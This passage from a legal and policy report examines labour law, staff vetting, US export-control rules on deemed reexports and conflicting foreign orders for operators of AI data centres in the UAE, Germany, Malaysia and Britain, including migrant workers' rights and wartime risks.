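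| Ban on joining a competitor | Up to two years, within limits | Up to two years, if the employer pays for it | Void once the job has ended |

EU data protection law allows employers to process criminal records only under official control or where a law specifically permits it. A German operator can ask a technician about a conviction for data theft, but it would struggle to justify asking about an old driving offence. Rejecting people for their nationality raises separate problems under equality law.

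Staff in a German workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council. If they do, the operator needs the council's agreement before introducing any technical system that can monitor staff behaviour or performance, including door logs and cameras. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can delay a system but can't always prevent it. The operator should start talks with the council well before the chips arrive.

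Some limits also apply without a works council. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use evidence from a program that had secretly recorded everything a web developer typed. The employer had installed it without concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty. An AI developer that wants to record every technician's screen continuously is likely to face the same objection.

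Emirati employers have more freedom to monitor staff, though recording private conversations without consent can be a crime there. In all three countries, a system that logs each access to a server or key is easier to defend than one that tracks a person all day. Requiring two people to open a server rack together takes very little personal data and would make theft much harder.

### Dismissal and non-compete terms

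Removing someone's access is usually faster and safer than dismissing them. Suppose the operator finds a technician with an unauthorised hard drive in the server hall. It can cancel the technician's pass within minutes in any of the three countries, but the rules on pay differ. The UAE allows up to 30 days' suspension on half pay during an investigation. Malaysia allows two weeks on at least half pay. In Germany the operator would normally have to keep paying full wages.

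UAE law restricts dismissal without notice to ten grounds. One is disclosing a work secret, but only if the employer suffered a loss or missed an opportunity, or the worker gained from it. A technician whom guards stopped at the door may not have disclosed anything. The operator could rely on another ground, such as abuse of position for personal gain, but it would need to prove the gain.

Giving notice is simpler, since an Emirati employer needs only a "legitimate reason". The statute defines unlawful dismissal as dismissing a worker for filing a serious complaint with the ministry or a lawsuit that proves valid, and it caps compensation at three months' wages. For a technician earning 40,000 dirhams a month, three months' notice and the maximum compensation would total 240,000 dirhams (about $65,000) before any end-of-service payment, which a developer that fears losing its weights would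 willingly pay.

A German operator with a works council has to consult it before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council has three days to respond to an immediate dismissal and a week for an ordinary one. Strong suspicion of theft can justify dismissal if the operator has first heard the employee's explanation. In Malaysia, a dismissed employee has 60 days to claim that the dismissal was without just cause or excuse, and the Industrial Court can order reinstatement.

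Developers may also want to stop technicians from moving to a competitor. An Emirati non-compete clause must be limited in time, place and type of work, and the employer has to prove harm in a dispute. The clause protects the employer's own secrets, but on the example campus the technicians work for the operator and the secrets belong to the developer. A German employer must pay at least half of the former employee's earnings for as long as the ban lasts. Malaysia's Contracts Act 1950 makes such clauses void after the job ends.

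Confidentiality agreements work in all three countries and address the risk more directly. A technician who joins another cloud company does the developer little harm unless they bring a copy of the weights or knowledge of the developer's security procedures.

### Local hiring quotas

Private companies in the UAE with at least 50 workers must raise the share of Emiratis in their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year. From July 2026, a company must pay 10,000 dirhams a month for each Emirati it falls short, according to Emirates 24/7's *MoHRE confirms 30 June deadline for private sector Emiratisation targets* (2026). StrongYes (2026), a guide for employers, says the cumulative target is 10% by the end of 2026 and that the rule applies to companies with mainland licences. Employers in free zones may therefore be exempt.

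If the example campus's operator has 100 skilled employees and only four are Emirati, it is six short and owes 720,000 dirhams a year, about $196,000. That is a small sum for a company running $2 billion of servers. Refusing to pay could do much more harm because, according to the Dubai government's *Emiratization*, the authorities may then restrict the company's work permits. Hiring Emiratis only on paper carries a fine of 100,000 to 1 million dirhams for each fictitious employee.

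Even contractors with only 20 to 49 workers had to employ two Emiratis by the end of 2025 if they operated in certain sectors. Saudi Arabia has a similar programme, and Hajjaji advises that long-term operating contracts require the parties to collect and report local hiring figures. Penalties there can include exclusion from public contracts and, in some cases, suspension of the business licence.

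The UAE depends heavily on talent educated elsewhere. Just Security cites an estimate that around 15% of its AI talent was educated in the country, compared with over 50% in Saudi Arabia and Singapore, nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel. The 15% includes foreigners who studied in the UAE and excludes Emiratis who studied abroad, so it doesn't show what share of the talent would count towards the quota.

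Foreign specialists have so far been willing to move to the UAE. In 2025 the country gained 4.4 AI professionals for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, the second-highest rate in the world, according to Stanford figures in The National (2026). But those figures predate the war with Iran, and foreign specialists can leave if they find work elsewhere.

An EU state couldn't copy the Emirati quota, because it generally may not favour its own citizens over those of other member states. Malaysia protects local staff mainly during redundancies, when an employer must dismiss foreigners before Malaysians in similar jobs.

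### The right to strike

Germany's constitution protects unions' right to call strikes over a collective agreement. Malaysian unions can strike only if two-thirds of the members entitled to vote support it in a secret ballot. Under UAE labour law, collective disputes go to the ministry and, if mediation fails, to a committee whose decision is final.

Gulf states ban unions, exclude migrants from them, or restrict them so tightly that they are meaningless, according to *Gulf States* (2026), published jointly by Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Migrants who strike risk arrest and deportation.

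A strike by server technicians would affect the example campus slowly. At Meta's fault rate of roughly 8% a year, a fortnight without repairs would leave about 0.3% of its chips out of service. A strike by the crew that runs the cooling and power could disrupt the campus much sooner. That crew often works for the owner or a contractor, so the operator may not be a party to the negotiations.

### Conditions for construction workers in the Gulf

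On paper, Emirati law gives construction workers fairly extensive protection. Employers may not charge workers for recruitment, even indirectly, or keep their documents. They must provide licensed accommodation or a housing allowance. The normal maximum working week is 48 hours, and labour inspectors may enter the workplace.

Public evidence about builders on the Gulf's AI campuses is scarce, so the best comparison is with other large energy and construction projects. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a campaign group, interviewed 34 migrants on Saudi renewable energy projects. All 34 had paid recruitment fees, averaging more than $1,600, and 11 reported retaliation for complaining. No employer or outside body had asked any of them about their working conditions.

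According to Changemakr, another 34 migrants, working for 14 local subcontractors on solar and wind projects in the UAE, told the human rights group Equidem about recruitment fees, wage theft and illegally long hours in dangerous heat. FairSquare (2026) reports slum housing and excessive hours among workers for contractors of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, based on 27 interviews.

These samples are small, and researchers who look for abuse are more likely to meet people who have suffered it, so the findings can't show how common abuse is across the Gulf. But different groups found similar problems in two countries, and a data centre's builder may well hire from the same labour suppliers. A legal ban on recruitment fees also does little if an agent in Nepal collects the money before the worker leaves home.

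The law protects workers from dangerous heat only crudely. Several Gulf states ban outdoor work around midday in summer, but Human Rights Watch argues that the limits should depend on the actual temperature. A road builder in the UAE described working outdoors at 48°C.

Companies can often leave responsibility for workers with their suppliers. Under the Emirati statute, a company that takes on outsourced work is solely liable for its own workers' rights unless it and its client agree otherwise. An American operator could agree to share that liability, or at least pay for independent interviews with workers. It would learn more from these than from a supplier's signature on a code of conduct.

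Companies and governments have offered little in response. The Business and Human Rights Centre interviewed 26 of the Saudi workers again in 2026 and found an "alarming failure" by multinational companies to provide remedies (*It would change my life*, 2026). In January the Saudi government asked the International Labour Organization to close a complaint by African trade unions early.

Better official statistics might still undercount accidents, since employers everywhere have reasons to record too few. TIME (2026), reporting on injuries at Stargate sites in the United States, cites a 2004 study which estimated that official US logs missed between 33% and 69% of work injuries and illnesses.

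### Refusing to work under attack

On 1 March 2026, the day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, the country's labour ministry recommended remote work for three days. Pavithran (2026) reports in *UAE's MOHRE recommends remote work for private sector* that the ministry made an exception for vital roles that require physical attendance. A software engineer could work from home under that advice, but a guard or a technician who replaces broken servers probably couldn't.

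Employees in the UAE have no automatic right to refuse to come in to work. Michael Chattle, a lawyer in Dubai, told The National (2026) that those who refuse could lose pay or be dismissed. Morgan Lewis's *Managing Employees in the Middle East During the Current Crisis* (2026) distinguishes people who can't reach work, whose absence may be justified, from those who could come but refuse. It adds that an employer may find it hard to justify withholding salary from someone who can do the job from home.

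The labour law lets workers quit without notice if there is a "grave danger" that the employer knows about but doesn't remove. The implementing rules list seven such dangers, including ignition sources, live electrical wires and hazardous chemicals, but not military attack. So even if another drone strike is more likely to kill, a technician who fears one has a much weaker case than a technician told to enter a burnt hall with exposed cables.

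Lawyers disagree about whether the conflict adds to an employer's duty to provide a safe workplace. Morgan Lewis writes that it doesn't, while Kennedys' *Impacts of the Middle East crisis on employment* argues that the duty now includes assessing security threats. The statute requires a "safe and appropriate work environment" without excluding wartime risks, so Kennedys' reading seems better. It would also be more prudent for an operator whose site Iran has publicly threatened.

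Workers have clearer rights in the other two countries. EU law forbids employers from punishing staff who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Since 2024, Malaysian employees have had the right to leave if they reasonably believe they are in imminent danger and the employer has failed to remove it.

A migrant who walks out of a job in the UAE can be dismissed without notice after more than seven consecutive days of absence without a good reason, and a foreigner who abandons the job generally can't get another work permit for a year. An Abu Dhabi chef told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Nepalis pay $2,000 to $2,686 for such jobs, often with borrowed money. Human Rights Watch also reports that Bahrain excluded migrants from its emergency wage support, although they make up three-quarters of the private workforce.

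A Nepali security guard was among the migrants killed in the Gulf by late March. Emirati law sets compensation for a death at work at two years' basic wages, with a minimum of 18,000 dirhams and a maximum of 200,000. The family of a guard on a basic wage of 1,500 dirhams a month would receive 36,000 dirhams, or about $9,800. An operator that needs staff on site during an attack could offer them much better life insurance and let them take shelter without losing pay. Both would cost very little compared with the chips.

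## When export rules exclude workers whom equality law protects

An operator in Abu Dhabi that keeps a Lebanese technician out of the server hall may be obeying an American export licence and breaking Emirati labour law at the same time. American officials worry that people with ties to an embargoed state will pass on what they learn, so export rules sort workers by nationality, residence or past employers. Many host states forbid employers to sort people by nationality when they hire staff or assign work. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not resolve this conflict. Under the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in August 2026, complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse a company from complying with the other.

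The general rules exclude fewer people from data centre work than many employers assume. The strictest terms are in individual licences, which affected workers may never see.

### When access counts as a release

The EAR restrict the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner, which happens when an inspection reveals it or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Standing next to a chip is therefore not enough by itself to count as receiving an export. BIS adopted this definition in 2016 and explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily a release.

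A Chinese technician who replaces a failed GB300 board on the example campus handles a controlled item but doesn't learn how to design or make one. If the operator gave the technician Nvidia's confidential circuit designs, that would be a release.

Even the circuit designs might not need a special licence. According to eCFR's *Regional stability*, as of June 2026 the licence requirements for advanced chips and their technology don't apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports. The National Law Review notes that older anti-terrorism controls still cover such releases, but they affect only a few nationalities, such as Iranians and North Koreans. BIS rewrote the neighbouring rules on countries in November, so an employer should check that the exclusion remains.

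The abandoned control on model weights also required no licence to reveal weights to permanent employees of companies based in the United States or its closest allies, whatever the employees' nationality. The Commerce Department can still impose a much wider ban by letter, as it did in June 2026 when its ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

An engineer of any nationality may also handle a properly encrypted file, because having access to encrypted technology isn't a release. The operator needs the same permission to hand over the key as to hand over the technology if it knows that the engineer will use the key to read something that requires a licence. An engineer who opens a controlled file with a password causes the release, and BIS can hold the engineer liable even if they didn't know what the file contained.

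### Which nationality counts

The EAR treat a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In archived advice, BXA (renamed BIS in 2002) gave the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen and is then treated as British. BXA also said there that the EAR neither prohibit nor regulate the hiring of foreigners.

Abroad, § 734.20 of the EAR adds three main exceptions. All of them require the company to be authorised to have the technology itself. It can then reveal the technology to an employee from a third country in any of these cases:

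- The company knows that the technology could go to the employee's most recent country without a licence, or under a licence exception.
- The employee is a national only of countries in Country Group A:5, the EAR's most favoured group, and the release takes place in one of those countries or in the United States.
- The release takes place in a country where the company operates, the company has effective procedures against diversion, and the employee has either a security clearance from the host government or a clean result from the company's own screening. British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch companies can use separate schemes that their governments agreed with Washington.

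The second exception became available in Abu Dhabi only in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. India has been in the group since 2018, but an Indian engineer in Abu Dhabi didn't qualify before July because the release would have taken place in a country outside the group. BIS limited some of the UAE's new benefits to approved recipients (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026), but that limit applies to a separate licence exception, so on a plain reading it doesn't affect § 734.20.

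The table applies these rules to the example campus, assuming the campus is in Abu Dhabi, the operator's local company employs everyone, and the technology is controlled for each nationality.

| Employee's only nationality | Is a release a deemed reexport? | Simplest way to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati | No, because the release is in the employee's own country | None needed |
| American | No, because the employee isn't a foreign person | None needed |
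| Indian | Not if the second exception applies | Regular employment |
| Filipino | Not if the third exception applies | Host clearance or company screening |
| Chinese | Not if the third exception applies | Host clearance, since company screening is hard to pass |

A Lebanese engineer who became a Canadian citizen last year and kept both nationalities fails the second exception, because one nationality is outside the group. The first exception may still apply, because it depends only on the most recent country. An employer that rejects the engineer because of the Lebanese passport alone is therefore applying a stricter rule than the EAR require.

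The second and third exceptions cover only "permanent and regular" employees. These include people employed for at least a year and long-term contractors who work full time and exclusively for the company, under its direction. A contractor who comes in for a week to swap servers doesn't qualify. This exclusion seldom affects the work itself, because swapping servers reveals little technology, but it gives operators a reason to keep manuals and source code away from short-term staff.

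### Screening by contacts

Companies screen employees for ties to embargoed states. Under the regulation, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access", but the rule presumes a risk of diversion if an employee has "substantive contacts" in such a state. These include regular travel there, a home, a business relationship, a salary from that state, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals.

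Read literally, that last item includes a weekly call to parents in Beirut or Chengdu. BIS can decide that a particular employee isn't a risk, and it surely had business and intelligence contacts in mind more than families. But few Chinese or Lebanese citizens could truthfully say they have no contact with their fellow citizens, so a rule that doesn't mention their own nationality can still exclude most of them.

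The test can also identify people whom a nationality check would miss, such as an American who travels to Shanghai every month for a side business. It is therefore better at finding spies and easier to defend in court.

### What Microsoft's licence reportedly required

Axios' *Scoop* (2024) provides the clearest evidence of a staff ban at a foreign AI data centre. It reported in December that the United States had approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. Two people familiar with the deal said the licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel "from" countries under an American arms embargo and anyone on BIS's Entity List. A third source said the licence also barred people under Treasury sanctions and that the government had approved it in September.

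The word "from" could refer to a person's nationality, location or employer. Axios adds that the restrictions cover people physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation headquartered there. None of these categories is based on nationality, so if the list is complete, Microsoft could give building access to an employee who is a Chinese citizen living in Abu Dhabi.

If the licence restriction were based on nationality, Microsoft would have to exclude many more people. The embargoed group includes Lebanon, Iraq and Sudan, and many engineers from all three work in the Gulf. The measure could mainly affect Arab staff, although American politicians discuss it almost entirely in terms of China.

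Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment, and the licence isn't public. The sources agree on the main terms, so some restriction very likely existed. It presumably still applies to the chips Microsoft imported under the licence.

An operator that is unsure what its licence means has a strong incentive to read its restrictions broadly, because admitting the wrong person risks a very large fine from BIS, while wrongly excluding a technician in the UAE is likely to lead to a labour complaint at worst. A technician can therefore lose a job over a condition that may never have applied to them.

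### Vetting by employment history

BIS avoided this ambiguity when it wrote staff rules for the Data Center Validated End User programme. The guidelines that CustomsMobile reproduces required operators to vet everyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. The vetting looked for two things:

1. The operator had to check whether the person was on an American sanctions list.
2. It had to look at the person's past employers. Anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of an embargoed state, or for a company on the Entity List, "should be excluded". People who had worked for other companies based in those states needed extra vetting of their continuing ties.

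The list does not include nationality. A ban on passing chips to people who work for embargoed governments likewise applied to "persons of any nationality". The guidelines came closest to a nationality test in their ownership rules, which treated ties between an operator's leaders and citizens of embargoed states as a possible counterintelligence concern.

This can produce different results from a passport check. A German who once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, fails, while a Chinese citizen whose only employer was Siemens in Munich passes. But "government" covers many employers in a country with a large public sector. The guidelines contain no exception for a former teacher at a Chinese state school or a nurse from an Iraqi public hospital, though neither has much to offer an intelligence agency.

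BIS has very probably repealed the guidelines, but they are still a good model for a licence condition because they show that BIS thought an operator could protect chips and weights without asking for passports.

### What host law forbids

Article 4 of the UAE's labour law bans discrimination that weakens equal opportunity in getting or keeping a job. English versions translate one of the protected grounds as either "nationality" or "national origin". A Lebanese citizen born in Beirut is probably protected under both translations, but the difference could matter for someone who has changed citizenship.

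The article exempts measures that favour Emiratis, such as hiring quotas, but has no exception for foreign export rules. Employers who break it can be fined between 5,000 and 1 million dirhams ($1,360 to $272,000). But the law has no separate compensation scheme for rejected applicants, so they have little to gain from complaining. The employment law of the Dubai International Financial Centre explicitly names nationality and lets an employer argue that a job truly requires a certain characteristic.

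British law is much stricter. The Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality and national origins. An employer generally can't justify treating someone worse because of either, and compensation has no upper limit. The Act makes exceptions for conduct that British law requires, for proportionate steps to safeguard national security, and for jobs with a genuine occupational requirement. The first exception doesn't cover an American licence, because it isn't British law. The operator of a data centre in Britain might argue that keeping model weights from a hostile state also protects British security, but it would have to show that excluding a whole nationality was proportionate. That would be difficult to show if the job was a technician's, replacing fans and power supplies.

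A British employer could defend the Validated End User approach more easily. A ban on former employees of the Chinese army affects Chinese citizens more than others, so it may be indirect discrimination. But the Act allows that if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

EU law leaves a gap in protection for workers whom export rules exclude. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin but expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. In the *Jyske Finans* case, a Danish finance company had asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because of his birthplace. The EU's Court of Justice read the directive narrowly in 2017, holding that a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnic origin.

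Other rules protect some workers from nationality discrimination. EU citizens who move to another member state have a right to equal treatment there, and so do most non-EU citizens with long-term resident status, which usually takes five years to gain. Member states can also go further. French labour law, for example, prohibits discrimination based on a person's belonging to a particular nation. A Chinese engineer who arrived in Frankfurt last year has the least protection. German equality law covers ethnic origin but not nationality as such, so the engineer would have to persuade a court that the employer had used nationality as a proxy for ethnicity.

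An engineer born in China who is an American citizen is better protected against an American operator than any of these workers. The EAR don't treat the engineer as foreign, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin even when the job is in Abu Dhabi. The operator therefore can't cite the deemed reexport rules as a reason to exclude the engineer.

### Earlier disputes in arms factories

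Arms companies faced this conflict long before AI data centres did. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, restrict access to American weapons and the technical data needed to make them. A foreign company that built parts from American designs needed permission to show those designs to employees who were dual or third-country nationals. American officials considered every nationality a person held and sometimes their country of birth, so a naturalised Canadian could be excluded for having been born in Haiti.

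A trainee at Bell Helicopter's plant near Montreal was excluded under the US arms export rules (ITAR) and complained to Quebec's human rights commission. Bell settled in 2008 for an undisclosed sum. Workers also complained at an armoured-vehicle factory in London, Ontario, which General Motors had sold to General Dynamics in 2003. Ontario's human rights commission negotiated a settlement that included compensation and steps to limit the effect on other employees. Because both cases settled, no court decided whether ITAR could excuse the discrimination.

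Canada's Supreme Court came closer in 2015, in a related case about pilot training. Bombardier had refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, because American authorities had denied him security approval. Quebec's human rights tribunal awarded Latif more than C$300,000, but he lost on appeal. The Supreme Court found no evidence that the American decision was connected to his ethnic or national origin. It also warned that a company can't "blindly comply" with a discriminatory foreign decision without risking liability.

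Under that judgment, a data centre operator can't justify excluding a worker simply by citing a US government requirement, but the worker has to prove why the US government wanted them excluded. That is hard to prove when the licence is confidential. The worker's best chance may be to ask a court to order the employer to disclose the licence condition.

Tribunals in several Australian states dealt with the problem in advance by granting arms companies, including Boeing and BAE Systems, temporary exemptions from equality law so that they could comply with ITAR. The tribunals usually attached conditions, such as explaining to staff why the company was asking about nationality, looking for other work for anyone it moved, and reporting regularly on how it used the exemption. The exemptions protected the companies from compensation claims by removing a right that the excluded workers would otherwise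 have had.

In 2011 the State Department added an exemption to ITAR, § 126.18, that allowed approved foreign companies to share unclassified items and data with regular employees of other nationalities. The employees needed either a security clearance from the host government or screening for contacts with embargoed countries. BIS later put nearly the same test into § 734.20, along with the British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch schemes. Pressure from allied governments and human rights bodies had changed the written rules, though not necessarily how they were applied.

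Foreign data centres and arms factories both depend on goods that are subject to American export rules and hard to replace, so both have to apply those rules to people who are legally entitled to work there. But the deemed reexport rules give a data centre much less reason to exclude anyone. A server technician can replace boards for years without seeing a chip design, while a machinist in an arms factory may need a controlled drawing every day.

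The case for restricting physical access is stronger at a data centre, because one person with enough time and equipment might copy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But that risk depends on what someone does in the server hall, and an Indian or American technician could be bribed just as a Chinese one could.

Canadian and Australian workers also had unions, public human rights bodies and governments that bought American weapons and could negotiate on their behalf. A Sudanese technician in Abu Dhabi has none of these and may need the job to keep a residence permit. The Canadian settlements are a better guide to what could happen at a site in Britain or Canada than to what an excluded worker in the Gulf can expect.

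### When employers go too far at home

American authorities have also penalised employers who used export rules as a reason to discriminate. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 civil penalty to settle a Justice Department case. The company had combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work, and required lawful permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start. The EAR don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so GM had burdened people whom the export rules didn't restrict.

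In smaller, similar cases, the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 and Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 after limiting jobs to certain groups of workers. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023 for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, then dropped the case in February 2025 under a new administration.

These penalties are far smaller than the possible fines for an export violation, so being too cautious about BIS's rules again costs an operator less than breaking them. The immigration law behind the penalties also applies only to hiring in the United States. A Filipino engineer in Abu Dhabi couldn't use it, even if the operator used an exact copy of its American hiring form there.

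### Remedies and who pays for them

An operator that wants to employ an excluded worker has four main options.

| Remedy | What it does | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for the individual | BIS approves one named person | The worker, who has to wait and may be refused |
| Redesigned access | The worker stays away from a few sensitive tasks | The employer and the colleagues who take over those tasks |
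| Screening by conduct | The employer asks about contacts and past jobs | All staff lose some privacy, and people with family in embargoed states may fail |
| Statutory exemption | The host state makes the exclusion lawful | The excluded worker, who loses the job and the legal claim |

A licence for one person suits a specialist whom the operator can't easily replace. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, some applications need a technology control plan covering matters such as physical security. BIS's standard conditions, set out in *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, limit the person's access to the minimum technology needed for the role described in the application, so a promotion could require a new request. The government aims to resolve licence applications within 90 days, but a technician on a temporary visa may not be able to wait that long, and an employer with other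 candidates won't want to.

This kind of licence permits the release of technology to a person, but it doesn't override a condition in the data centre's own licence that keeps the person out of the building. To change that condition, the operator has to ask BIS to amend the site's licence.

Redesigning access is usually fairer and quicker. The operator can keep chip designs and decryption keys off the site, so that nobody there needs an exception to handle them. It can also escort an employee who hasn't passed vetting, since the Validated End User guidelines applied their employment-history test only to people with unescorted access. If a technician spends a quarter of each shift in the server hall with an escort who earns 40,000 dirhams a month, the escort's time would cost 10,000 dirhams a month, or about $2,700, which the operator can easily afford.

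The escorted technician is still at a disadvantage. Colleagues may resent the extra work, and a person who can never hold the keys may find it hard to become a shift leader. An operator can reduce this disadvantage by applying the same restrictions to everyone. If all technicians work in pairs and none can decrypt the weights alone, a Lebanese technician's working day looks the same as an Indian colleague's.

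Screening by conduct makes most sense for the few people who manage keys or can copy large amounts of data. Under § 734.20, the employer must keep the screening records for five years or the length of the employment, whichever is longer, and make them available to BIS on request. In Germany, sending an American agency a list of an employee's trips and foreign friends would raise serious data protection problems, and the works council would probably have a say in the questionnaire. A security clearance from the host state avoids that transfer because the host government does the checks itself, but it may not be available to a recent migrant.

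The screening would also be fairer if employers asked about ties that create real pressure or loyalty, such as a salary from a foreign army. Employers learn very little about the risk of theft by asking whether someone phones their mother.

A statutory exemption gives the employer certainty, but it protects workers only if the legislature attaches conditions. If the UAE or Britain enacted one, the Australian tribunals' conditions would be a sensible minimum. A time limit would make the operator prove every few years that it still needed the exclusion. A duty to find other work for excluded workers would help existing staff but not applicants, whom the operator could simply reject.

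The conflict is easiest to prevent before BIS issues the licence. An operator can ask for a condition based on current employers, sanctions and past military or intelligence work rather than nationality, and propose escorts for anyone who needs more checks. If BIS insists on nationality, the operator should ask for the exact wording in a form it can show to staff and a labour court. It could also promise to pay anyone it has to move off the site until it finds them an equivalent job, because the employer chose to accept the licence and the technician had no say.

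## When two authorities give incompatible orders

A company that receives incompatible orders from two states has no court it can ask for a ruling that binds both. Judges in Washington and Abu Dhabi each apply their own country's law, and can punish a company that has staff or money within their reach. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, both sides have to consent, and a judgment usually takes years. The outcome therefore depends on how much each country's courts consider the other's law, and on who can physically carry out each order.

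### How American courts weigh foreign law

American judges approach these conflicts through comity, which means respecting another state's laws and decisions without being strictly bound to follow them. In the leading case on evidence abroad, people injured in a 1980 plane crash in Iowa sued the plane's makers, two companies owned by the French state, and asked for documents kept in France. The companies replied that French law allowed them to hand over the documents only through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts collect evidence for another's.

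In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that American courts may use the treaty but don't have to try it first. It told them to consider five factors:

- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how badly a refusal would harm important American interests, and how badly compliance would harm those of the state where the information is

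The Court didn't say how much weight each factor should get. Justice Blackmun, writing for four of the nine justices, feared that trial judges would weigh the factors badly and wanted them to try the treaty's procedures first in most cases. His concern is reasonable because the judge weighing the two states' interests is an official of one of those states.

A company that can't fully obey a valid order may still escape the worst punishment. In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a Swiss holding company sued to recover more than $100 million in assets that the United States had seized during the Second World War. The U.S. government suspected the company was a front for the German chemical group I.G. Farben and asked for its Swiss bank's records. Disclosing them was a crime in Switzerland, and the Swiss Federal Attorney also "confiscated" them but left them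 at the bank.

The company collected waivers from the bank's customers and permissions from the Swiss government, and over several years produced more than 190,000 documents. The trial court dismissed its claim anyway because some records were still missing. The Supreme Court upheld the order to produce the records but reversed the dismissal, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. The trial court could still draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records.

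The Court also distinguished a purely formal confiscation of records from one in which someone else physically takes them. The operator has a much better excuse in an American court if host police carry off the disks that hold the example campus's access logs than if a ministry merely forbids it to copy the logs.

A company can also argue that a foreign state forced it to break American law. Under the Restatement (Fourth), a court may excuse the violation or reduce the penalty if the company would probably have suffered severe sanctions abroad and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware accepted this defence from oil companies that had refused to supply an American refiner because Venezuela's government had forbidden the sales.

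A company that says foreign law forced it to break US law needs good evidence of what the foreign law requires. When Chinese vitamin makers said their government had required them to fix prices, China's commerce ministry confirmed it, but the US Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges need not treat such a statement as conclusive. An appeals court ruled for the companies in 2021 and threw out a judgment of about $147 million against them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would probably be less receptive to this defence from a data centre operator, because under the Export Administration Regulations, obeying foreign law doesn't excuse a violation.

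### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids people to obey certain foreign orders. France's 1968 statute bans the disclosure of economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings unless a treaty allows it. The EU's 1996 statute covers only a list of American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The list doesn't include the EAR, so a European data centre can't rely on the EU statute against the chip rules.

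In April 2024, Canadian police demanded account data connected with four internet addresses on OVHcloud servers in France, Britain and Australia. According to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*, the company risked contempt of court in Canada if it refused and, under the French law, a fine of up to €90,000 and six months in prison for those responsible if it obeyed. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to the data.

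In September 2025 an Ontario judge ordered a French parent company to hand over data despite France's blocking statute. The judge held that the company had a "virtual presence" in Canada because its group does business there, and that it ran little risk of prosecution in France because the authorities rarely enforce the statute. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a blog post by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, objects that a foreign law is binding even if it is rarely enforced. It also points out that France had offered to speed up a request under its legal assistance treaty with Canada.

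The second objection is stronger, because Canada could have obtained the data without asking anyone to break French law. OVHcloud was reportedly appealing in December 2025. If other courts adopt the judge's reasoning, France will have a reason to prosecute more companies, since a blocking statute that isn't enforced gives companies little protection abroad.

Another Ontario court, however, let the carmaker BMW black out irrelevant personal data in documents for a lawsuit because of European privacy law, according to *International Comity Prevails* (2024), an account by BMW's own lawyers at Fasken. The two results are compatible because the court didn't need the data BMW blacked out, while the Canadian police needed the data OVHcloud was withholding.

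### Article 48 and the CLOUD Act

Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works a little like a blocking statute. A foreign court's or agency's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without one, a company may still sometimes disclose the data lawfully under the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. The article protects only information about people, so it doesn't cover the name of a company that rents 1,000 chips, though it does cover the name of the company's account manager. A company that breaks the GDPR's transfer rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

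The US CLOUD Act pulls the other way, since it covers data that American providers store abroad. But it includes a procedure for challenging an order. The provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change the order if it reasonably believes two things:

1. The customer isn't an American and doesn't live in the United States.
2. Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government.

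The court then considers factors much like those in *Aérospatiale*. A government qualifies if it has a special agreement with the United States and gives providers a similar right to object. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, but no Gulf state appears to have one. The procedure covers only the content of communications, not a customer's name or payment details. In every other case, the provider has to rely on ordinary comity. Richardson and colleagues note that China has also passed laws requiring its companies to hand over data stored abroad, so a Chinese cloud company could face the same conflict.

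Each of these rules guides only the authorities of its own legal system. Emirati judges don't have to follow the American practice of comity, and a French statute can't stop a judge in Ottawa from issuing an order. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Aérospatiale* that neither an American order nor a French prohibition has the effect it would have "in a world of only one sovereign".

Agreements under the CLOUD Act come closest to a shared rule, because each government removes its own legal obstacles to certain orders from the other. But they cover only data for investigations of serious crime, and don't settle who may take a rack of chips or switch off a model.

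The example campus in the next four events is in Abu Dhabi. Its Emirati owner isn't on BIS's list of approved recipients and received the chips under an individual licence.

### A court seizes the servers

The owner falls behind on a loan, and a local bank persuades an Abu Dhabi court to seize 40 of the 486 racks and sell them. Those 40 racks are worth about $165 million, and some hold the developer's weights. A bailiff can carry out the order with police help.

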